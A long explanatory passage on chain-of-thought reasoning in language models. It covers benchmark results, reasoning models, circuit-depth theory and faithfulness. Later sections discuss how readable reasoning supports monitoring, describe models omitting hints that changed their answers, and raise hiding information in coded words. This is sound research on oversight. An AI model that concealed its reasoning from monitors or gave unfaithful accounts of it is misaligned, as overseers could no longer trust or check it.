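| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

PaLM and LaMDA are Google models, and GPT-3 and Codex are OpenAI's. Using only eight examples, Wei and colleagues reached 56.9% with PaLM, slightly above the previous best of 55%. OpenAI researchers had achieved that earlier result by fine-tuning GPT-3 on such problems and adding a second model to check its solutions.

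The gain depended on how many steps a problem took. PaLM 540B solved 94.1% of single-operation problems with or without written steps. On MultiArith, a set of problems that take several operations, written steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

The gain also depended on the model. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with the method than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters. But in their table, PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion, while the much larger LaMDA gained only 8 points. Later small models also benefit. Llama 3 8B, as large as the smallest PaLM, answered most of Balesni and colleagues' new two-hop questions once it could write out the steps, although they had fine-tuned it on similar chains. The threshold probably depended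 as much on how developers trained models in 2022 as on size.

Written steps might help for reasons other than working through the problem, so the researchers tested three alternatives. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In the second, it wrote as many dots as the equation had characters, which gave it extra tokens without content. In the third, it wrote the steps after the answer, where they could help the model retrieve relevant knowledge but couldn't affect the answer itself. The table shows LaMDA 137B's scores on GSM8K, on the easier word problems of MAWPS, and on a task where the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone.

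| | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 99.6% |

The GSM8K column is weak evidence by itself, since LaMDA solved few of these problems under any condition. The coin-flip results are conclusive for this model, which did no better than chance unless it wrote the steps before the answer. The equation helped on MAWPS, presumably because a model can often get the equation for an easy problem directly from the question.

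The result for dots has held up less well. An equation is usually shorter than a full written solution, so the dots gave the model less extra room than the steps did. Greenblatt's tests also showed that later models gain from filler tokens, so Wei and colleagues' finding applies to the models of their time.

Accuracy varied with who wrote the examples. When three of the researchers each wrote their own steps for the same example questions, LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K, well above the 6.5% it scored with direct answers. On the coin flips, it scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's.

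### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that a model can reason step by step without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model continued from there. They then ran the model again on the whole text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a short answer.

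"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) tested the prompt "Let's think step by step" on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Without any worked examples, the model solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems when asked directly and 78.7% with this sentence added. On GSM8K, the sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples with written steps did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but eight with only the answers reached just 33.8% and 15.6%.

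The wording mattered a good deal. The researchers tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase before the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Any phrase that made the model start on a solution helped, and the others left it near its ordinary score.

The instruction did not improve results on commonsense questions, and the model's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house". When it answered directly, it had chosen the expected answer, "child's room".

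The gains Kojima and colleagues measured also depend on the baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, the instruction raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% when the researchers asked for the answer in one way. When they asked in another way, the model scored 54.3% without the instruction and 52.3% with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 12.7% must reflect a problem with the format of the answers.

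The benchmarks in these experiments now leave little room for better models to stand out. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K in 2023, and MultiArith and the coin flips were nearly solved in 2022. Some newer models may also have seen GSM8K questions in training. Current tests use much harder problems, and GPT-6 Astra solves 77% of one set of competition problems without writing any steps. The wording of the prompt also matters less now. In 2024 tests on 14 models, worked examples did about as well as a plain instruction to reason.

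### Reasoning models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought without being prompted to. These are called reasoning models, and they include OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so this training does not require people to write worked solutions.

Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in the survey *LLM Post-Training*, describe the update as follows:

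∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) · A_t ]

Here J is the average reward, π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability the model gives token x_t after the text so far, and A_t is the advantage, which measures how much better than expected that choice turned out. Changing the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇J raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, so the written steps change even if only the final answer earns a reward.

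The resulting chains are much longer than the few sentences in Wei and colleagues' examples. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with its optional reasoning mode on, wrote about 8,003 tokens of reasoning per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Telling reasoning models to "think step-by-step" now adds little. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added the phrase to the prompts of four such models and found no gain on competition problems from the MATH dataset. It still helped slightly on factual questions, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two datasets for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Ma and Hewitt suspect that reinforcement learning has already taught the models to reason well about mathematics, but not about recalling facts.

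### Mathematics and logic gain most

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined where chain-of-thought helps. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph, by 12.3 points in mathematics, and by 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

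"To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

Sprague and colleagues split the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU. The method therefore mostly helps with questions that need a calculation, such as a physics problem, rather than with history questions.

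Still, in the 13 datasets on knowledge, common sense and looser kinds of reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain, 26 of them on MMLU or its harder successor. Ten of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA, which isn't surprising because its questions have to be broken into steps.

Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from chain-of-thought on MuSiQue, even though its questions need two to four hops. GPT-4o's score did jump on SOCRATES, but that benchmark excludes unknown facts and known shortcuts, so almost the only thing left that can go wrong is combining the facts. MuSiQue also includes questions that a model gets wrong because it lacks or misreads a fact, and questions that it can answer without the middle step. Chain-of-thought helps less with both kinds, so multi-hop questions in general may gain much less from it than the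 SOCRATES results suggest.

The averages may overstate the benefit of chain-of-thought. Researchers probably publish more comparisons for tasks where they expect a gain, so the 0.7-point gain outside mathematics and logic is, if anything, too high. Chain-of-thought also uses more computation than a direct answer, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair test would give the direct method the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several different prompts.

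In most tests of reasoning models, more reasoning helps with some kinds of task but not others. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), it generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games in the 2025 benchmark OptimalThinkingBench, but does little or nothing in 72 of the benchmark's domains. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, turning on the reasoning mode improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler labels, such as whether a review is positive, it made results worse in 36% to 57% of comparisons.

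On some tasks, reasoning fairly reliably makes models worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench but did worse in every pairing on ToMATO. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests character-level tasks such as spotting palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with reasoning off and 0.819 with it on when the prompt contained one example. Google's Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes.

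Images can make chain-of-thought harder, because a model has to put what it sees into words. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, asked models spatial questions about pictures, such as which of two shapes is in front. A short chain-of-thought significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. After writing a false statement about the picture, these models tended to follow the statement instead of the picture. Six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, lost no accuracy.

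### Written reasoning and single facts

Two studies from 2026 found large gains from chain-of-thought on recalling single facts, even though recalling one fact takes no intermediate step.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested whether each of 13 models had stored each fact and whether it knew it. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could give the answer when prompted with the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It counted as knowing the fact if it also answered four ordinary questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of these questions followed the direction of the text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (who first played at the Boardwalk?).

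Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Among models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It rarely helped with facts they hadn't stored, so the models were mostly finding stored answers rather than working them out or guessing.

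The gains were largest where direct recall was worst. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on the others.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that the stored knowledge was the same either way. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 56.9% on questions about entities such as people and places. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but got the right one with reasoning by listing the kings in order.

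They also counted how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right, with and without reasoning. The gap between the two modes often widened as the number of attempts grew. It should have narrowed if reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, so some answers were practically out of reach without reasoning. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer.

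About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions involve a single hop, and the more complex ones gained no more than the simple ones. The complex group is small, so a moderate difference could have been missed. Even so, this result makes the gains on multi-hop questions harder to interpret. If a model answers a two-hop question correctly only when it writes out the steps, the steps may have helped it combine two facts or just recall one of them. Better recall explains little of the gain on Greenblatt's questions, because Claude Opus 4.5 could recall almost all the single facts without writing anything. It could explain much of the gain on questions about obscure people.

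These results contradict the OptimalThinkingBench finding that written reasoning helps little or not at all on simple factual questions. The difficulty of the questions probably explains most of the disagreement. A model that can already name the capital of France has nothing to gain from reasoning about it, while SimpleQA-Verified consists of questions that models often get wrong. The fact-recall studies show that Sprague and colleagues' rule is too narrow for current models, because written reasoning helps with stored facts that are hard to retrieve as well as with calculation and logic.

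### When a "direct" answer contains reasoning

In 2022, researchers could get a direct answer by leaving the written steps out of the examples. Newer models often write steps anyway. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 did so by default when given a reasoning problem, so the researchers told the models to answer immediately and checked how early in the response the answer appeared.

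Switching off a model's reasoning mode is a weaker check. With the mode off, Qwen3.5-27B still wrote about 1,664 tokens per MATH-500 problem, more than enough for a complete solution. Comparing the two modes can therefore show what a very long chain-of-thought adds over a shorter one, but it understates what writing steps adds over answering at once. This may partly explain the small or negative gains in some of the recent studies.

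Companies also don't always show users what their models write. Calderon and colleagues could set the reasoning budget of GPT-5 and Gemini to zero, but Greenblatt found no such setting for Gemini 3 Pro and had to look for indirect signs of hidden reasoning. In Zhang's study of spatial questions, Claude Opus 5.5 used 196 hidden reasoning tokens on one item when it was supposed to give only its answer. Google's interface for Gemini 4 Argon didn't report a count of these tokens, so nobody outside the company could tell how many it used.

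Comparing a reasoning model with an older or non-reasoning relative avoids the problem of hidden steps in one of the two, but the models then differ in training as well as in whether they write out their reasoning. Training can also distort comparisons of one model with reasoning switched on and off. A model trained mostly with reasoning on may do worse with it off simply because it had less training in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues checked for this by leaving the mode on but replacing the model's reasoning with one short, meaningless sentence. Repeating the sentence until it was as long as the original reasoning gave better results than using it once, so the difference in training can't explain the whole gain.

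Anand and colleagues similarly note in their survey of reasoning methods that a gain may come from the prompt, retrieved documents or the structure of a benchmark instead of better reasoning. The clearest measurements of what chain-of-thought's written steps add still come from forcing a short answer and counting its tokens, as Greenblatt did when he capped Gemini's output at 20 tokens.

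## Why writing down intermediate steps helps

Written steps add no information beyond what is in the prompt and the model's weights, yet GPT-4o scored far higher on SOCRATES when it could write out its steps. Researchers have three explanations, and more than one may be right. Writing down one result may let the model use its whole network to look up the next fact. Writing may also allow more dependent steps than fit in one forward pass, or let the model connect facts that never appeared together in its training text. All three explanations assume that the model uses what it writes, which experimenters have tested by altering the written steps.

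### A fresh lookup for each fact

Suppose a model has to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and first writes that the singer is Stevie Wonder. His name is now part of the input, so only a one-hop question is left, and the model can use all its layers to answer it. A model that answers directly may identify him only halfway through the network, after the layers best suited to recalling his mother have run.

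*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing down an intermediate result as resetting its depth to zero. A result that took the whole network to compute becomes an ordinary input once the model has written it down. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a standard Transformer has no other way to pass information from later layers back to earlier ones.

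Writing down an intermediate result also changes its form. Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model can't look up Hay's birthplace from the hidden state that makes it write "Hay". Once it has written the name, its input contains the same tokens that appeared next to the birthplace in training.

If this explanation is right, a model that writes out its steps should do about as well on a chain as on the separate facts. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered Greenblatt's multi-hop questions almost as accurately as the single-fact ones. Biran and colleagues' back-patching, which sends a late hidden state through the early layers again, also repaired some failures without any writing. A more direct test would let a model write "Stevie Wonder" and then disable the early layers at that position. If the model again failed to name his mother, the fresh lookup would have been what helped.

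Fresh lookup can't be the whole explanation, because written steps also help with problems that require no stored facts, such as long sums.

### Room for more dependent steps

A ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 4 and 5. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap (3, 4, 4, 5) only has to read the last position it wrote and apply the next swap. With a thousand swaps, the list would be longer, but each step would be no harder.

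A model that answers at once must process all the swaps in one forward pass. It can first work out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, instead of taking the swaps one by one. The first two swaps, for example, together send a ball from 1 to 4, from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 3. The model can then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. This takes two rounds for four swaps and ten for a thousand. The number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed, so the model should fail on a long enough sequence.

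Theorists make this argument precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A Transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can compute only what a shallow circuit can, meaning one whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. The theorems below assume the standard conjecture that shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve problems like tracking swaps for inputs of every length.

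Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, using arithmetic modulo a prime number to avoid fractions. They proved that a model with a fixed number of layers can't give the answers directly for inputs of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. If the model writes out the steps as a person would, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, at any length. They attribute this to each written token feeding back into the network, which makes the effective depth grow with the length of the text.

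The gain from writing down intermediate steps depends on how many the model writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute with different numbers of steps, given an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of shallow circuits |
| About log n | Little more, and they found no concrete problem where this many steps help |
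| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as tracking swaps |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

With about n² steps, a model can also work out whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. This resembles answering a multi-hop question without being told which facts form the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal add that taking many steps is often impractical, since each one requires a full forward pass.

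Li and colleagues proved that a model of fixed depth can carry out any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. At each step, the model writes the value of one gate. Attention fetches the values of the two gates that feed into that gate, and the feed-forward network combines them.

They also trained small Transformers on a version of the swaps problem in which each input can rearrange five items in any way. Without written steps, accuracy stayed around 20% in most of the settings they tried, the same as guessing one of five positions. With written steps, the models solved the task. The models without written steps also saw every intermediate result as a training target but couldn't read their own results back in, so the gap isn't just due to extra information in training. On modular addition, which a model can do largely in parallel, shallow networks handled reasonably long inputs without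 written steps.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can. Their models mostly scored below 60% when they had to answer directly, but with enough examples they learned to write correct step-by-step solutions, including for inputs longer than those in training.

### Why the theorems don't explain two hops

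All these results concern problems whose size grows without limit. A two-hop question requires two dependent lookups however long the prompt is, and a 32-layer network has enough layers for both, so no theorem of this kind rules out a direct answer. Some models do answer two-hop questions directly, and small networks trained on enough examples follow four-hop chains.

In a related result from 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a Transformer with a given number of layers fails to compose a sequence of functions once the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for Qwen2.5-7B this length is about 10^(10^34) tokens, whereas benchmark questions have a few hundred or a few thousand.

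But the pattern the theory suggests does appear in ordinary tests. Kurtulush gave three open models 800 questions from each of four benchmarks, once with answers capped at 32 or 64 tokens and once with room for written steps. With written steps, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.1% to 91.1%. Across the three models, accuracy rose by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and ARC. Direct answers also became less accurate as questions required more dependent steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level.

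Kurtulush takes this as evidence of a limit on serial computation. The falling scores alone don't show that, since a model that sometimes errs at each hidden step would also do worse on longer problems. The evidence for the benchmarks' depth is also weak. Kurtulush classes GSM8K among the problems that need unlimited depth, but its questions take two to eight steps, and when a second model labeled the benchmarks by type of computation, its labels often differed from Kurtulush's. The results are consistent with a practical shortage of depth in today's models, but also with a fresh lookup at every step.

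### Facts that training never shows together

A third explanation is that most training documents cover a few closely related things, so a model often sees directly related facts together but rarely sees a long chain of them. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's article on France names the capital and its article on Paris describes the climate, but the article on France usually doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use what it learned from both articles.

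A small example shows what the model gains. Suppose A is whether a town lies on the coast, B is whether it has a harbour, and C is whether it has a fish market. Some training texts mention A and B together and others B and C, but none mentions A and C. Half the towns are coastal, and these are the true probabilities:

- 90% of coastal towns and 10% of inland towns have a harbour.
- 80% of towns with a harbour and 10% of towns without one have a fish market, wherever they lie.

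The probability that a coastal town has a fish market is then

P(C | A) = P(C | B) · P(B | A) + P(C | no B) · P(no B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Prystawski and colleagues found that when models are asked directly about coastal towns and fish markets, without having seen examples that link the two, they tend to give the overall frequency of the answer, here 45%. A model that first writes whether the town has a harbour makes only predictions it was trained on. Nine times out of ten it writes that there is a harbour and then gives 80%. Otherwise it gives 10%. The average over many attempts is 73%, though any single attempt is too high or too low.

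Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a chain of variables, going through the middle variables reduces this systematic error when only neighbouring variables appear together in training. They then tested this on ten artificial worlds of 100 linked yes-or-no variables, training a ten-layer GPT-2-type network on a million samples from each. Most samples covered only a small neighbourhood of linked variables. They tested the network on 25 pairs of strongly related variables per world that never appeared together in training.

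On these pairs, the network estimated probabilities much more accurately when it first generated the intermediate variables. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help, so the extra text alone didn't explain the improvement. The network did about as well when it chose its own intermediate variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Intermediate steps gave almost no benefit when each training sample showed nearly all the variables at once. They also helped little when the samples grouped variables that didn't strongly influence one another, because the network then had no reliable single steps to chain together. When the network had seen two related variables together in training, its direct answers were already nearly perfect.

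This fits the results on SOCRATES, where Yang and colleagues removed every question whose head and answer entities occurred together in a document. By this account, written steps should help most on the questions that remained. It may also explain why steps add less on ordinary multi-hop benchmarks, where the head and answer entities often occur together.

The training text can't be the whole cause either, because the looped networks described earlier learned from the same separate facts as ordinary ones and could then combine many of them without writing anything. But the two explanations fit together. Training on neighbouring facts leaves the direct link unlearned, and an ordinary network can't easily chain the links it has learned unless it writes the middle one down. More combinations in the training text should therefore make writing unnecessary for short chains, but the circuit results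 imply that no amount of training text would be enough for chains that keep growing.

### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

If long calculations have to pass through written text, people can read part of a model's reasoning. To measure how much computation can happen without a readable trace, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform between one interpretable step and the next. In an ordinary language model, the tokens are the interpretable steps, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

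To avoid arguing about what counts as a layer, they count elementary operations. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a function to a single number. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, as in the cups example. The depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Nobody can find the shallowest one in practice, so the researchers report upper bounds. For the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, reading T tokens, the bound is

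depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T

At maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 steps for the smaller model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smaller model's bound. By contrast, writing a thousand tokens lets the model carry out up to a thousand passes in sequence, with readable text between them.

The measure describes what an architecture allows, which can differ from what a model has learned to do. During training, OLMo learned to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps, while its number of layers stayed the same. The result also depends on which steps count as interpretable. Redwood Research proposes counting a step as interpretable if it produces text and the model first learned to produce that text by imitating material people can understand. Under this rule, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a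 model's depth, even if it makes the written reasoning harder to read.

Redwood calculates that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and this figure has grown slowly in recent years. The two groups count operations differently, so their numbers aren't comparable. Looping would increase depth faster, and Redwood thinks that just doubling it would equal years of growth in ordinary models. Redwood also thinks public evidence is consistent with greater depth being one reason the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is harder to monitor.

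### Does the written text do the work?

A model might choose its answer first and then write steps that had no effect on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant and eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, truncated each one after every sentence in turn, and asked the model to answer from each truncated version.

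On three sets of school science questions, cutting the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Without any steps, the model correctly answered 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems. This suggests that the model relies on its written steps mainly when it can't answer correctly without them. One exception was LogiQA, a set of logic questions, where cutting the chain often changed the answer even though full chains raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

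The researchers also put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. It had evidently calculated from the altered text. Rewording the chains made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact wording.

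These tests show that the written steps affect the answer on hard questions, but not that the steps mention everything that affected it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two experiments on what models leave out. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into exam questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

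Young repeated the test with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The figures depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In an earlier analysis of the same cases, Young used three methods of deciding this and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Models can also give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning without a planted hint, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025).

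Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can't report every influence on a network's calculation, so a chain may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their tests on three small models, when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of chains didn't mention it. But when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured an option, Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning this at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. One mention in 16 attempts is a generous standard, since somebody who reads a single chain will probably miss the hint.

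They also found that chains that never mention the hint can still carry part of its effect. For instance, if the hint is a professor's opinion, a model might list facts that favour the professor's option and then choose it because of those facts.

### When a model can't leave the steps out

In the hint experiments, a model can follow the hint by copying a letter from the prompt in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write down that a professor recommended option A. But in the two-hop experiments, a model that can't combine two facts internally has to write the bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder, or something that identifies it, before it can look up the second fact.

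In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR similarly suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that demand memory or planning, not as a full account of how the model reached its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that METR and another team, which included Shah, tested this in 2025 on tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor while still solving the task.

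How far this protects a reader depends on the model as well as the question. GPT-4 would have had to write down the bridge entity in most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, whereas GPT-6 Astra can often manage four or five hops without writing any of them. Lanham and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2023, finding that larger models relied less on their written steps than smaller models did on most tasks. A model could also, in principle, hide information in its written steps by using ordinary-looking words as a code. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test found no such code in the model they studied, but that result can't rule one out in later models trained much more heavily on reasoning.

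### Do the steps have to be words?

The arguments about depth and fresh lookup apply whenever a result from the late layers gets back to the early layers, even if that result isn't text. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta proposed a method called COCONUT, in which the model feeds its final hidden state back as the next input instead of picking a token. Researchers call these states continuous thoughts.

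A continuous thought can carry far more information than one token, and the model doesn't have to settle on a single word, but people can't read the thought directly. If nobody can interpret the thoughts, the model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of thoughts, so even a small model of this kind could soon have a greater opaque serial depth than the largest open models that reason in text.

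Whether such models use the extra depth to work step by step is a separate question. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined CODI, a 2025 method in which a model learns continuous thoughts by imitating the hidden states it has when it writes its steps out. They trained a three-layer network on chains of arithmetic:

s₁ = x₁, and each later s = (previous s × next x) + 1, modulo 50

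For the inputs 7, 4 and 9, the bridge state is 7 × 4 + 1 = 29, and the answer is 29 × 9 + 1 = 262, which is 12 modulo 50. The network has six continuous thoughts before it must answer.

With two hops, the network did form the bridge state, which Liang and Pan could read from the thoughts with the logit lens (29 in this example). When they blocked the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The network retrieved the last input, here the 9, directly from the prompt and combined it with the bridge state at the end.

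With three hops, Liang and Pan found both bridge states, but from four hops on they could usually find only the last one or two. The arithmetic partly explains this. If an input is 0, the next state is 1 whatever came before, and if it is 10, only five states can follow. Steps like these erase earlier information, so the network can often succeed by tracking only the end of the chain. When Liang and Pan replaced the modulus 50 with a prime number, every input except 0 preserved all earlier information. Accuracy then dropped, and the signs of stepwise reasoning weakened or vanished.

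The experiment used one method and a tiny network, so larger models with continuous thoughts may do better. Still, it shows that a network that can feed results back won't necessarily compute each step in turn. Words have a practical advantage because pretraining has already taught the model to continue from them. A continuous thought is a new kind of input that the model has to learn to use, and in CODI it learns this from a version of itself that writes its steps down.

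## How written chains go wrong

Once a model has written a step, every later step can build on it, even if it is wrong. A model that writes that Michael Jackson sings "Superstition" will probably go on to recall Jackson's mother correctly, and its answer will be wrong all the same. (Unfaithful chains are a separate problem, because there the written steps may have little to do with the answer.)

### Four kinds of mistake

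The model often lacks a fact it needs or recalls it wrongly. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked for the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong of Korea. The model wrote that her husband was King Gojong and that Gojong's father was Heungseon Daewongun. The second statement is true, but her husband was King Heonjong, whose father was Crown Prince Hyomyeong.

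A model can also combine the right facts wrongly. One comparison question asks who lived longer, Theodor Haecker (1879–1945) or Harry Vaughan Watkins (1875–1945). A model could recall all four dates and still choose Haecker because 1879 is the larger number. A typical error in logic problems is to reverse a rule, concluding from "cats are carnivores" that every carnivore is a cat.

Some chains go wrong because they use the wrong facts, even though every statement in them is true. Zhang asked GPT-3.5 what a mushroom's source of food and growth is. The model described the mycelium, the network of threads that makes up the mushroom's body and absorbs nutrients, and gave that as its answer instead of the expected one, rotting organisms. The model got 77% of such science questions right when the prompt supplied only the facts needed, and 59% when four out of five supplied facts were irrelevant.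 Zhang found that the model tended to pick facts that shared keywords with the question.

Finally, a model may choose an unhelpful step early and never go back to try another. Saparov and He (2022) tested this with small sets of rules in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are also mammals. The model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. After establishing that Fae is a carnivore, it might write that Fae is a mammal, then a vertebrate, and so on. These later statements follow from the rules but don't help the model decide.

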